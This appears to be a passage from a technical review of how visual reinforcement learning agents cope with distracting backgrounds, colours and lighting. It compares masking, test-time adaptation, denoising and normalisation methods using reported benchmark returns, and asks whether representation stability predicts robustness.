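Mask prediction alone matched SGQN in the plain scene but kept only 40% of its return on video-hard, while SGQN kept 80%. The combination therefore improved transfer to video-hard without improving learning in the plain scene.

SGQN uses its masks only in training, so at test time the agent still receives the whole image. If an early mask omits the ball in ball-in-cup-catch, the first loss trains the critic to ignore the ball, which makes later masks more likely to omit it too. The ordinary critic loss opposes this, because the ball affects the reward. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that SGQN relies on reasonably good masks at the start.

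*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) masks every image in both training and testing. A small network, the Masker, assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the image multiplied by these numbers. The Masker adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent's total, and learns only from the critic's loss. Hiding a pixel the critic needs raises the critic's error, and the gradient then makes the pixel visible again. Hiding an irrelevant pixel lowers the error only if that pixel would otherwise make the critic's estimates worse, so MaDi trains on overlays.

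The overlays were essential. Adding the Masker to SAC without overlays raised the mean video-hard return over six tasks only from 175 to 183, while adding it to SVEA with overlays raised the mean from 481 to 664. The largest improvement was on ball-in-cup-catch, from 327 to 758, but walker-walk did not improve.

Grooten and colleagues also tested MaDi on a real robot arm that moves a camera towards a red circle on a monitor. Near the end of an episode, MaDi earned 1.95 reward per step with a plain screen and 0.74 with videos playing on it, while SVEA earned 1.18 and 0.47. MaDi did better in both settings, but it kept 38% of its plain-screen reward when videos played and SVEA kept 40%, so the mask did not reduce the relative loss.

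### Masks from depth

The Masker can itself fail in scenes that differ from the one it was trained in. *DeGuV* reports that, in a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, MaDi's mask left 76% of the image visible in an easy test and 54% in a hard one, so the agent's input still changed with the scene.

DeGuV instead computes its mask from a depth image, which records the distance to each point. New colours or a video on the wall do not change these distances. In the same example, DeGuV left 16% of the image visible in both tests. As in MaDi, the critic's loss trains the mask network, so hiding something the task needs should increase the critic's error.

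The tests used three seeds for each of four robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes textures, colours and lighting. The table shows the share of training return that each method kept.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGuV | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| MaDi | 80% | 32% | 25% |
| SVEA | 83% | 23% | 24% |
| SGQN | 76% | 42% | 31% |

DeGuV also adds a contrastive loss and uses a depth camera that the other methods lack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

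Depth cannot distinguish objects that differ only in colour. In the monitor task, the red circle and the video are on the same flat screen, so the mask network cannot use depth to keep the circle and remove the video. Real depth cameras also produce noisy images, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper shows DeGuV running on a real arm without further training and producing masks similar to those in simulation, but gives no success rate.

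### Masks from a segmentation model

Wang, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model*, use a mask model that learned from other images. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) trained on 11 million images to outline whatever object a user points to. Their method, SAM-G, automates the pointing:

1. A person outlines the task's objects in one image from the training scene and marks three points on each.
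2. SAM and DINOv2 compute features for the outlined objects and the marked points.
3. In each new image, SAM-G finds the locations with the most similar features and gives them to SAM as points on the object. It also marks the location least like the object as background.
4. SAM outlines the objects, SAM-G refines the outline twice, and the agent receives an image with everything else removed.

SAM-G adjusts only two of SAM's weights, which takes about ten seconds. Neither the critic nor the reward trains the mask, so if SAM leaves the pole out of the mask in cartpole, the agent's training can't restore it. The table gives mean returns over eight tasks, with three seeds each.

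| Agent | Color-hard | Video-easy | Video-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 332 | 365 | 66 |
| DrQ-v2 with SAM-G | 737 | 818 | 770 |
| PIE-G | 789 | 723 | 534 |
| PIE-G with SAM-G | 792 | 793 | 730 |

DrQ-v2 trains only with small image shifts, yet it scored 770 on video-hard once the masks removed the background, because its encoder no longer had to ignore the video. The masks did not help PIE-G with new colours, probably because this test also recolours the body, which the masks leave visible.

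These scores depend heavily on the mask model. On four of the tasks, replacing SAM with Mask R-CNN, an older segmentation network, reduced the mean video-hard return from 830 to 87. The agent had also trained with Mask R-CNN's poorer masks, but it still averaged 481 on video-easy, so the masks must have become much worse on the harder backgrounds. Removing DINOv2 reduced the mean to 589. Most of that loss came from cartpole-swingup and ball-in-cup-catch, where the policy needs to see a thin pole or a small ball. SAM-G takes longer to run than PIE-G or SVEA, even with a faster version of SAM.

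SAM-G leaves the agent's architecture unchanged, but the agent trains on masked images from the start. So SAM-G's results do not show that masking would repair a policy trained on unmasked images.

### Training the encoder during deployment

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAD, which adapts the encoder while the agent acts. During training, the encoder learns from SAC's losses and from an inverse dynamics loss, which measures the error in predicting the action taken between two successive images. Rewards are unavailable at deployment, but the inverse dynamics loss needs only the images and the actions taken. After each environment step, PAD makes 32 randomly cropped copies of the latest observations and takes one gradient step on this loss. The update changes the encoder and the inverse dynamics network but leaves the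 policy's own layers fixed.

Comparing the same trained agent with and without these updates isolates the effect of adaptation. The table shows the published returns averaged over nine tasks with new colours and eight with video backgrounds, using ten seeds per task.

| Test | SAC | SAC with inverse dynamics | The same agent with PAD | The same agent without PAD in the training scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
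| New colours | 467 | 489 | 532 | 755 |
| Video backgrounds | 497 | 533 | 569 | 800 |

PAD recovered about 16% of the return lost to new colours and 14% of that lost to videos, so the fixed policy could use the adapted representations. The policy is not necessarily responsible for the remaining drop, because PAD may not have fully restored the representation. PAD trains the encoder to produce representations from which the action can be predicted, and these may differ from the ones the policy learned to use.

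When Hansen and colleagues discarded each update after one step, the mean return with new colours was only 497, so most of PAD's improvement came from accumulating many small updates.

As changes accumulate, the encoder may also drift away from what the policy needs, and nothing in PAD explicitly prevents this. Performance did not generally decline in episodes ten times the usual length, and PAD improved the return on six of seven tasks. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the encoder stayed useful because training had already optimized it for both losses.

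Adaptation failed badly in a maze task where the agent had to collect green columns and avoid lanterns. With inverse dynamics as the extra loss, switching on PAD reduced the agent's return in its training maze from 585 to −416, although the maze had not changed. When the extra loss was instead predicting how far an image had been rotated, PAD improved the return in all four altered mazes and reduced it only from 729 to 681 in the original. Inverse dynamics may have done worse because an agent can tell whether it turned left or right without telling a column from a lantern. The designer therefore has to choose a suitable loss before deployment, when the new scene is still unknown.

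On a real robot arm trained in simulation, PAD raised the success rate for pushing a cube from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth and from 72% to 84% under disco lights. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the improvements are six and three more successes. The cloth also increased friction, so that test changed the physics as well as the image.

### Mapping cluttered images back to clean ones

Self-consistent model-based adaptation (SCMA) keeps both the encoder and the policy fixed. Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, first train a Dreamer agent and its world model in the plain scene. In the test scene, they then train a new network, the denoiser, to turn each cluttered image into a clean one before it reaches the agent.

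They have no matching pairs of clean and cluttered images, so they use three indirect losses:

- **Consistency.** The frozen world model reconstructs the sequence of cleaned images, and the loss measures how far each cleaned image is from its reconstruction. The model has only seen the plain scene, so it reconstructs a leftover background poorly.
- **Recovery.** A second network has to recreate the cluttered image from the cleaned one. This discourages the denoiser from producing a clean walker in an unrelated pose.
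- **Reward.** The world model has to predict the reward that the agent actually received in the test scene from the cleaned images.

Without rewards, the correct solution may not be unique. Zhou and colleagues prove that their ideal objective cannot distinguish between mappings that produce the same distribution of cluttered images. If four clean images are equally likely, there are 4! = 24 ways to match them to four cluttered ones. Matching whole sequences of images and actions can rule out many mismatches, because the pose must also change correctly after each action. Using rewards as well can rule out more mismatches.

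The highest scores depend on these rewards. The table gives mean returns over five tasks, with three seeds per task. In the occlusion test, a grey rectangle covers a quarter of the image. MoVie is an adaptation method designed for camera changes.

| Method | Uses test rewards | Video-hard | Moving camera | Color-hard | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMA | Yes | 841 | 861 | 906 | 895 |
| SCMA | No | 317 | 451 | 646 | 312 |
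| PAD | No | 159 | 703 | 652 | 140 |
| MoVie | No | 58 | 713 | 196 | 66 |

Without rewards, SCMA averaged 432 over the four tests and PAD averaged 413. SCMA was much better with videos and occlusion, but PAD was much better with a moving camera. The reward loss helped the denoiser preserve small objects. On ball-in-cup-catch with video-hard backgrounds, SCMA scored 809 with rewards and 215 without them.

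SCMA also needs experience in the test scene, up to 400,000 steps for video-hard. On a fast graphics card, it reached 90% of its final return in ten minutes on walker-stand, but took 6.6 hours and 180 episodes on ball-in-cup-catch. SGQN scored 748 on video-hard without any test experience, so comparing that score directly with SCMA's 841 is misleading.

Changing the image has the advantage of letting several policies share a denoiser. The walker-stand policy scored 956 with a denoiser trained on walker-walk and 953 with one trained on walker-stand. But the walker-walk policy's score fell from 722 to 652 when it used the walker-stand denoiser instead of its own.

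The denoiser also depends on a good world model. SCMA scored only 19 on RL-ViGen's easy cube-lifting test, where the best competing method scored 69, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger world models would help. They also tested whether cleaned images made a real robot's actions easier to predict, using recordings rather than controlling the robot. The denoiser removed 10% to 33% of the extra prediction error caused by background fruit, blue light or changed lighting.

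### Which repairs leave the policy fixed

| Method | What trains the repair | Cleans the test image | Policy fixed before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | The critic's gradients and loss | No | No |
| MaDi | The critic's loss | Yes | No |
| DeGuV | The critic's loss | Yes | No |
| SAM-G | Mainly earlier training on segmentation | Yes | No |
| PAD | Inverse dynamics or rotation prediction in the test scene | No | Yes, but the encoder changes |
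| SCMA | A clean-scene world model, with test rewards for the best scores | Yes | Yes, and so is the encoder |

SCMA is the strongest evidence that a policy can maintain its performance when the scene changes. Its reward loss trains the denoiser to match observed rewards rather than increase them, so it does not learn to control the robot in place of the policy.

Zhou and colleagues also placed a denoiser trained on a Dreamer agent's experience in front of an unchanged SGQN agent. Under occlusion, SGQN's mean return rose from 276 to 519. Bertoin and colleagues report 938 for SGQN in the plain scene, so the denoiser recovered a little over a third of the loss. The Dreamer agent did much better than SGQN with cleaned images. Zhou and colleagues say this is because Dreamer's memory of earlier frames makes it less sensitive to the denoiser's mistakes.

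However, cleaning the image cannot show whether the encoder was unstable or the policy was too sensitive, because restoring the clean image corrects the action in both cases.

PAD changes only the encoder, but an adapted encoder can sometimes compensate for a problem elsewhere. In a simulated version of the pushing task, Hansen and colleagues changed the speed of the robot's hand, which does not alter how a given state looks. PAD still raised the success rate from 70% to 78% (35 to 39 of 50 trials), a difference small enough to be chance. When they also changed the object and the arm's mounting position, PAD raised success from 48% to 76%, but those changes affect both the image and the physics.

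## Does a more stable representation predict a more robust agent?

If unstable encoders make agents fail in new scenes, agents whose representations change less between scenes should lose less return. Researchers can test this by comparing agents' representation and policy deviations with their returns. The more robust training methods mostly have smaller deviations, but there are large exceptions, and distances measured in different encoders are hard to compare.

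### Six training methods on the same states

Lyu and colleagues measured how much distractors change the representations and actions of DrQ, CURL, PAD, SODA, SVEA and PIE-G. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps in a plain DeepMind Control scene and recorded a 1,000-step path there with the trained policy. They then changed the colours or put videos behind the body while keeping every state the same. At each step, they took the squared distance between the representations with and without the distractor, and did the same for the actions. They averaged these distances over the path, using 100 episodes with different distractors and five seeds.

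DrQ generally had the largest deviations, and its results varied the most. CURL and PAD had smaller deviations than DrQ, with a few exceptions. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G had small deviations on most tests.

The comparison uses rankings rather than a correlation coefficient. The next table lists the rankings beside published returns, averaged over walker-walk, finger-spin and cartpole-swingup, the three tasks with measurements for all six methods. PIE-G's returns come from the T2RD paper by Wang and colleagues, and the other returns come from *What Effects the Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024).

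| Method | Measured deviations | Return, color-hard | Return, video-easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Generally the largest | 627 | 567 |
| CURL | Usually smaller than DrQ's | 530 | 487 |
| PAD | Usually smaller than DrQ's | 634 | 643 |
| SODA | Small on most tests | 810 | 740 |
| SVEA | Small on most tests | 858 | 803 |
| PIE-G | Small on most tests | 852 | 765 |

The deviations separate the three stronger methods from the three weaker ones, but they do not rank the weaker ones correctly. CURL has the lowest return in both columns, although its deviations are usually smaller than DrQ's. A lower return in the training scene is unlikely to explain this, because Lyu and colleagues describe the methods' returns there as quite similar.

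A split into two groups is also weak evidence about the cause. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G all train some part of the agent on strongly altered images. This training could make the encoder more stable and, separately, make the critic or policy more tolerant. The correlation would then appear even if the encoder's stability contributed little to the agent's robustness.

### Where deviation and return disagree

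The clearest exceptions come from walker-stand, where Lyu and colleagues compared only DrQ, SVEA and PIE-G. DrQ had the smallest representation deviation of the three on color-hard and video-hard, yet it was the least robust. In the T2RD paper, DrQ scored 770 on color-hard and 252 on video-hard, compared with 960 and 852 for PIE-G. DrQ had the largest policy deviation on both tests, which is consistent with its lower returns.

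On video-easy, DrQ had smaller deviations of both kinds than SVEA and a higher return, 873 to 795. This fits the theory, even though it reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. However, the result depends on the version of SVEA. Lyu and colleagues used random convolution rather than photograph overlays, because overlays bring in outside images much as PIE-G's pre-training does. They describe the two versions as similar in performance, but SVEA with overlays scored 961 on this test in its original paper.

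The DrQ score of 873 also matches the one in the SVEA paper. The returns in this comparison therefore seem to come from earlier publications rather than from the agents whose deviations Lyu and colleagues measured. Returns can vary widely between seeds, so pairing each agent's deviation with its own return would be a stronger test.

PIE-G is another exception. On walker-walk with video-hard backgrounds, its representation deviation was close to DrQ's, but its published return is 600 and DrQ's is 121. Lyu and colleagues point out that the two encoders learned from different images and have different representation spaces, so they suggest comparing methods by policy deviation.

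### The scale problem

Multiplying an encoder's output by 10 and dividing the policy's first-layer weights by 10 leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but makes its representation deviation ten times larger. For example, if the encoder maps a pose to (0.2, 0.4) in the plain scene and (0.5, 0.8) in front of a video, the deviation rises from 0.5 to 5. Lyu and colleagues report the squared distance, which would be a hundred times larger.

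Separately trained encoders can produce representations at different scales, so the one with the smaller raw deviation is not necessarily more stable. The denoising factor removes the overall scale by dividing by a typical distance between states, but this does not correct for a change of scale in only some coordinates.

For example, suppose one coordinate records the pose, another records the background, and the policy ignores the background coordinate. Two images of the same state differ by 1 in the background coordinate, and two images of random states differ by 1 in both coordinates, so the denoising factor is (1.41 − 1) / (1.41 + 1) = 0.17. If the background coordinate becomes ten times larger, the factor falls to 0.002, although the agent's actions don't change. Rescaling each coordinate by its spread fixes this case, but it doesn't help when the encoder mixes pose and background across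 several coordinates.

Policy deviation avoids the problem because actions have fixed units, such as joint torques. It should also predict return better, because actions affect return more directly than representations do. However, it cannot show whether the encoder or the policy caused a change in action.

The average squared deviation can also hide important differences. A deviation of 1 on one step in a hundred gives an average of 0.01, and so does a deviation of 0.1 on every step. The single large error might make the walker fall, while the policy might easily correct the small ones.

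### Smoother policies

Lyu and colleagues attribute DrQ's poor results on walker-stand to a policy that overreacts to small changes in the representation. Their evidence comes from a different task, walker-walk, where the ratio of squared action change to squared representation change under a video background reached 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G.

These ratios depend on scale too, and the same tenfold rescaling would reduce 24 to 0.24. They also come from pairs of different states, both seen with the video. A policy should act differently in different states, so a large ratio is not necessarily a fault.

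A more relevant ratio would be the policy deviation divided by the representation deviation for the same state. On walker-stand, this ratio must be larger for DrQ than for PIE-G on color-hard and video-hard, because DrQ's representation moved less and its actions moved more. That supports the explanation for these two tests, although the ratio still depends on the scale of each encoder.

Training the policy to tolerate movement in the representation is a more direct test. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method called LSP that does this in two steps:

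1. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the representations vary most during training.
2. LSP adds random noise to the representations along these directions, scaled to the variance in each one, while the policy learns.

Because the noise grows with the variance, enlarging the encoder's output does not make the noise relatively smaller. LSP improved performance under unfamiliar visuals in a simple platform game, in Procgen's video games and in two robot-arm tasks, without reducing performance in the training scenes. It beat RAD on four of five Procgen games. Zelezetsky and colleagues do not aim for an invariant encoder, so their results suggest that an agent can become more robust without one. However, if the encoder keeps learning while LSP adds the noise, the encoder may change too, in which case the improvement would not come from the policy alone.

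They chose these directions after studying a frozen encoder in the platform game. New backgrounds, extra characters and changes to the player's appearance mainly shifted the mean and variance of the representations along directions in which the representations already varied during training. The first ten directions captured nearly all of the shift.

This analysis does not fully isolate the effect of changing the appearance. The training representations came from many player positions with one appearance, while the test representations came from one fixed state with many appearances. Representations from a single position have a different mean and a smaller variance than those from many positions, so some of the measured shift would occur even if the appearance had stayed the same.

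### Normalisation inside the encoder

*Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the encoder's intermediate features instead of the images or the policy's input. Each filter in a convolutional encoder produces a map of numbers, whose mean and standard deviation partly reflect the colour and contrast of the image. A layer called CrossNorm exchanges these two statistics between images during training:

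A′ = σ_B · (A − μ_A) / σ_A + μ_B

Here A is the feature map of one image, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and B is that of another. If μ_A = 2, σ_A = 1, μ_B = 5 and σ_B = 2, a feature of 3 becomes 2 × (3 − 2) / 1 + 5 = 7. The pattern across the image stays the same, but its overall level and contrast change. All the training images show the same scene and have similar statistics, so the method calculates μ_B and σ_B from a random crop to increase variety.

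A second layer, SelfNorm, multiplies each map's mean and standard deviation by learned factors. It operates in both training and testing, while CrossNorm operates only in training. The table shows the effect of adding each layer to DrQ, averaged over four DeepMind Control tasks, and to DrQ-v2 in a driving simulator with unfamiliar weather.

| Layers added | Color-hard | Video-easy | Video-hard | Driving |
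|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 590 | 156 | 54 |
| CrossNorm | 839 | 722 | 247 | 183 |
| SelfNorm | 269 | 237 | 125 | 71 |
| Both | 833 | 720 | 257 | 230 |

SelfNorm alone made the DeepMind Control agents much worse, possibly because the statistics varied so little in training that the learned factors overfitted to them. Nearly all the benefit on these tasks came from CrossNorm, which works like augmentation inside the encoder. In the driving simulator, the two layers together did best. In new weather, DrQ-v2 kept 14% of its training return without the layers and 97% with them, across two training conditions. Rain also changes how the car handles, so this test was not purely visual.

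The layers helped less on video-hard, where DrQ still averaged only 257. Adding them to SVEA raised its mean on the same four tasks from 502 to 615, so they can add to the benefit of overlays.

These returns do not show whether the encoder became more stable or the policy more tolerant. CrossNorm changes features inside the encoder, but some of that variation may reach the policy, which could then learn to tolerate it. Measuring both deviations before and after adding the layer would separate the two effects. The 2025 audit by Luo and colleagues came closer to such a test. It found that layer normalisation raised both the denoising factor and the return of agents with self-prediction, but it measured the two in separate experiments.

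### Consistent predictions of return

Wang and colleagues also start from the policy in their method, truncated return prediction (TRP). They bound the value an agent loses relative to the best policy by

2T √(C · ε)

where T is the length of the episode and ε is the average squared error of the agent's value estimates. C limits how much more often the agent's policy can reach any state and action than the best policy does. They treat the policy's behaviour on clean images as the best available, so a distractor that changes the agent's actions increases C.

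The bound is too loose to be of much practical use. C is at least 1, so with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 the bound is at least 200, twice the maximum discounted return in the earlier examples. C can also grow very quickly. If the distractor makes an action twice as likely at each of ten steps, that sequence of actions becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

TRP takes an image and the sequence of actions that followed it, and trains a network f to predict the total reward over those steps:

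½ ( f(x, actions) − G )² + ½ ( f(τ(x), actions) − G )²

G is the discounted sum of the observed rewards, and τ(x) is the image with an overlay. The stored actions come from different stages of training, so the network has to make consistent predictions for many policies, good and bad.

The TRP loss never compares the actions the policy chooses for x and τ(x), although Wang and colleagues describe it as policy consistency. The actor and critic train only on clean images, and the TRP loss trains the encoder they share. Any robustness the loss gives the policy must therefore come mainly through the encoder, as in SODA. The loss also does not require φ(x) and φ(τ(x)) to match, because f can give the same prediction for two different vectors.

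Over five tasks, TRP averaged 678 on color-hard and 658 on video-easy, compared with 624 and 590 for SVEA. All of TRP's advantage on color-hard and nearly all of it on video-easy came from walker-run and cheetah-run. TRP did worse than SVEA on the harder backgrounds of video-hard, averaging 409 compared with 470 in the T2RD paper, which uses a different set of five tasks.

To support the idea that learning from varied policies helps, Wang and colleagues compared SVEA with a version whose critic learned the values of one expert policy throughout training. Ordinary SVEA did better on every task. The variety of policies may explain this, but the modified version's critic also learned values for a policy other than the agent's own, which could harm the agent's training in other ways.

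### Nearest neighbours in photographed rooms

Freed and colleagues tested what determines distance in the representations of two world-model agents, VIBES and DreamerV3-12M, which controlled the robot arm in Realistic ManiSkill. For each of six seeds, they encoded 5,000 images from 50 episodes and rescaled each coordinate by its spread. They then found each image's five nearest neighbours in other episodes and counted how many showed the same room.

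| Agent | Same room, Lift Cube | Same room, Turn Faucet | Return, Lift Cube | Return, Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 8.0% | 5.6% | 562 | 757 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 40.9% | 41.0% | 607 | 851 |

An encoder that ignored the room would score about 1.1%, because the simulator draws the rooms from a pool of 88. If the draws are random, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes uses the same room is 1 − (87/88)⁴⁹, or about 43%. This is the maximum score, which an encoder would reach by grouping images entirely by room, and DreamerV3's result is close to it. VIBES grouped images mostly by something other than the room. In the examples that Freed and colleagues show, its neighbours had the gripper and cube in similar positions but in different rooms.

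Despite this large difference, the agents' returns did not differ significantly. A representation organised by background can apparently still contain the information the policy needs, at least in a model with three times as many parameters as VIBES.

The result is weak evidence about transfer, because the agents were trained and tested in the same pool of rooms. DreamerV3's policy may have learned to act correctly in each familiar room and could fail in a new one. Testing both agents in unseen rooms would show whether the difference in their representations affects their performance there.

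A similar test on reacher-easy showed a problem with defining stability and sufficiency by physical state. VIBES gave similar vectors to two images in which the arm and target had the same relative position but the whole arrangement was rotated around the centre. The encoder can merge these images harmlessly because the same joint torques work in both cases. However, perfect denoising is defined as requiring different vectors for different states, so merging them would count as an error.

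In the T2RD paper, Wang and colleagues made a related comparison on cartpole-swingup. They placed ten states in front of 40 unseen backgrounds each and plotted the 400 representations in two dimensions. T2RD's representations grouped by state more clearly than those of SGQN, PIE-G and SVEA, and T2RD also had the highest video-hard return on this task, at 725. But such plots distort distances, and one task is too few to establish a pattern. On walker-walk, T2RD scored lower than SGQN, at 444 compared with 739.

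### One policy under many changes

Testing a single trained policy under several scene changes removes the scale problem, because the encoder and policy stay the same. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with two robot policies trained on demonstrations. The researchers used an image generator to edit photographs from the start of ordinary trials, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table. They then measured the cosine distance between each edited image's representation and its nearest neighbours among ordinary images. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their length.

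An image counts as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the policy's known failure rate. They used the share of abnormal images under each change to predict how often the robot would fail. In more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve changes, the predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other.

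The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do more harm than a person standing nearby. Changing the height by a few centimetres reduced success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. But a new table height changes the task's geometry as well as the image. The distance therefore detects unfamiliar situations in general, including ones where a good representation should change.

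Majumdar and colleagues then collected new demonstrations under the three conditions where the measure predicted the worst performance. Further training on these demonstrations raised success in those conditions by two to seven times. The measure is therefore useful for choosing training data, but the new data could have improved the encoder, the policy or both.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found a similar pattern with scores that estimate a policy's uncertainty. The changes that these scores detected most reliably tended to reduce success the most, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 for three scores. However, mild image noise raised the scores of one set of detectors with no observed loss of success, so a high uncertainty score, like a large representation deviation, can be a false alarm.

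### Correlation and intervention

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Different training methods, as in Lyu and colleagues | The task and type of distractor | Differences in scale, augmentation, encoder design or policy |
| One policy under different changes, as in Majumdar and colleagues | The encoder and policy | Changes that hide objects or alter the task |
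| Training with and without an added component, as in Zelezetsky and colleagues | Most of the algorithm | Effects on other parts of the agent |

Träuble and colleagues scored frozen encoders before training any policy, so the policy could not have influenced the scores, but the encoders may still have differed in other ways.

A simulator allows a more direct intervention on a trained agent. At each step, researchers could draw the current state with and without the distractor, and give the policy a mixture of the two representations:

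z = φ(x) + k · ( φ(f(x)) − φ(x) )

The policy receives the clean representation when k = 0 and the distracted one when k = 1. Raising k gradually would show how much return the policy loses as the deviation grows. Repeating the test with random shifts of the same length would show whether the direction of a shift matters more than its length. The results would apply only to that policy, but neither the encoder's scale nor a difference in training could explain them.
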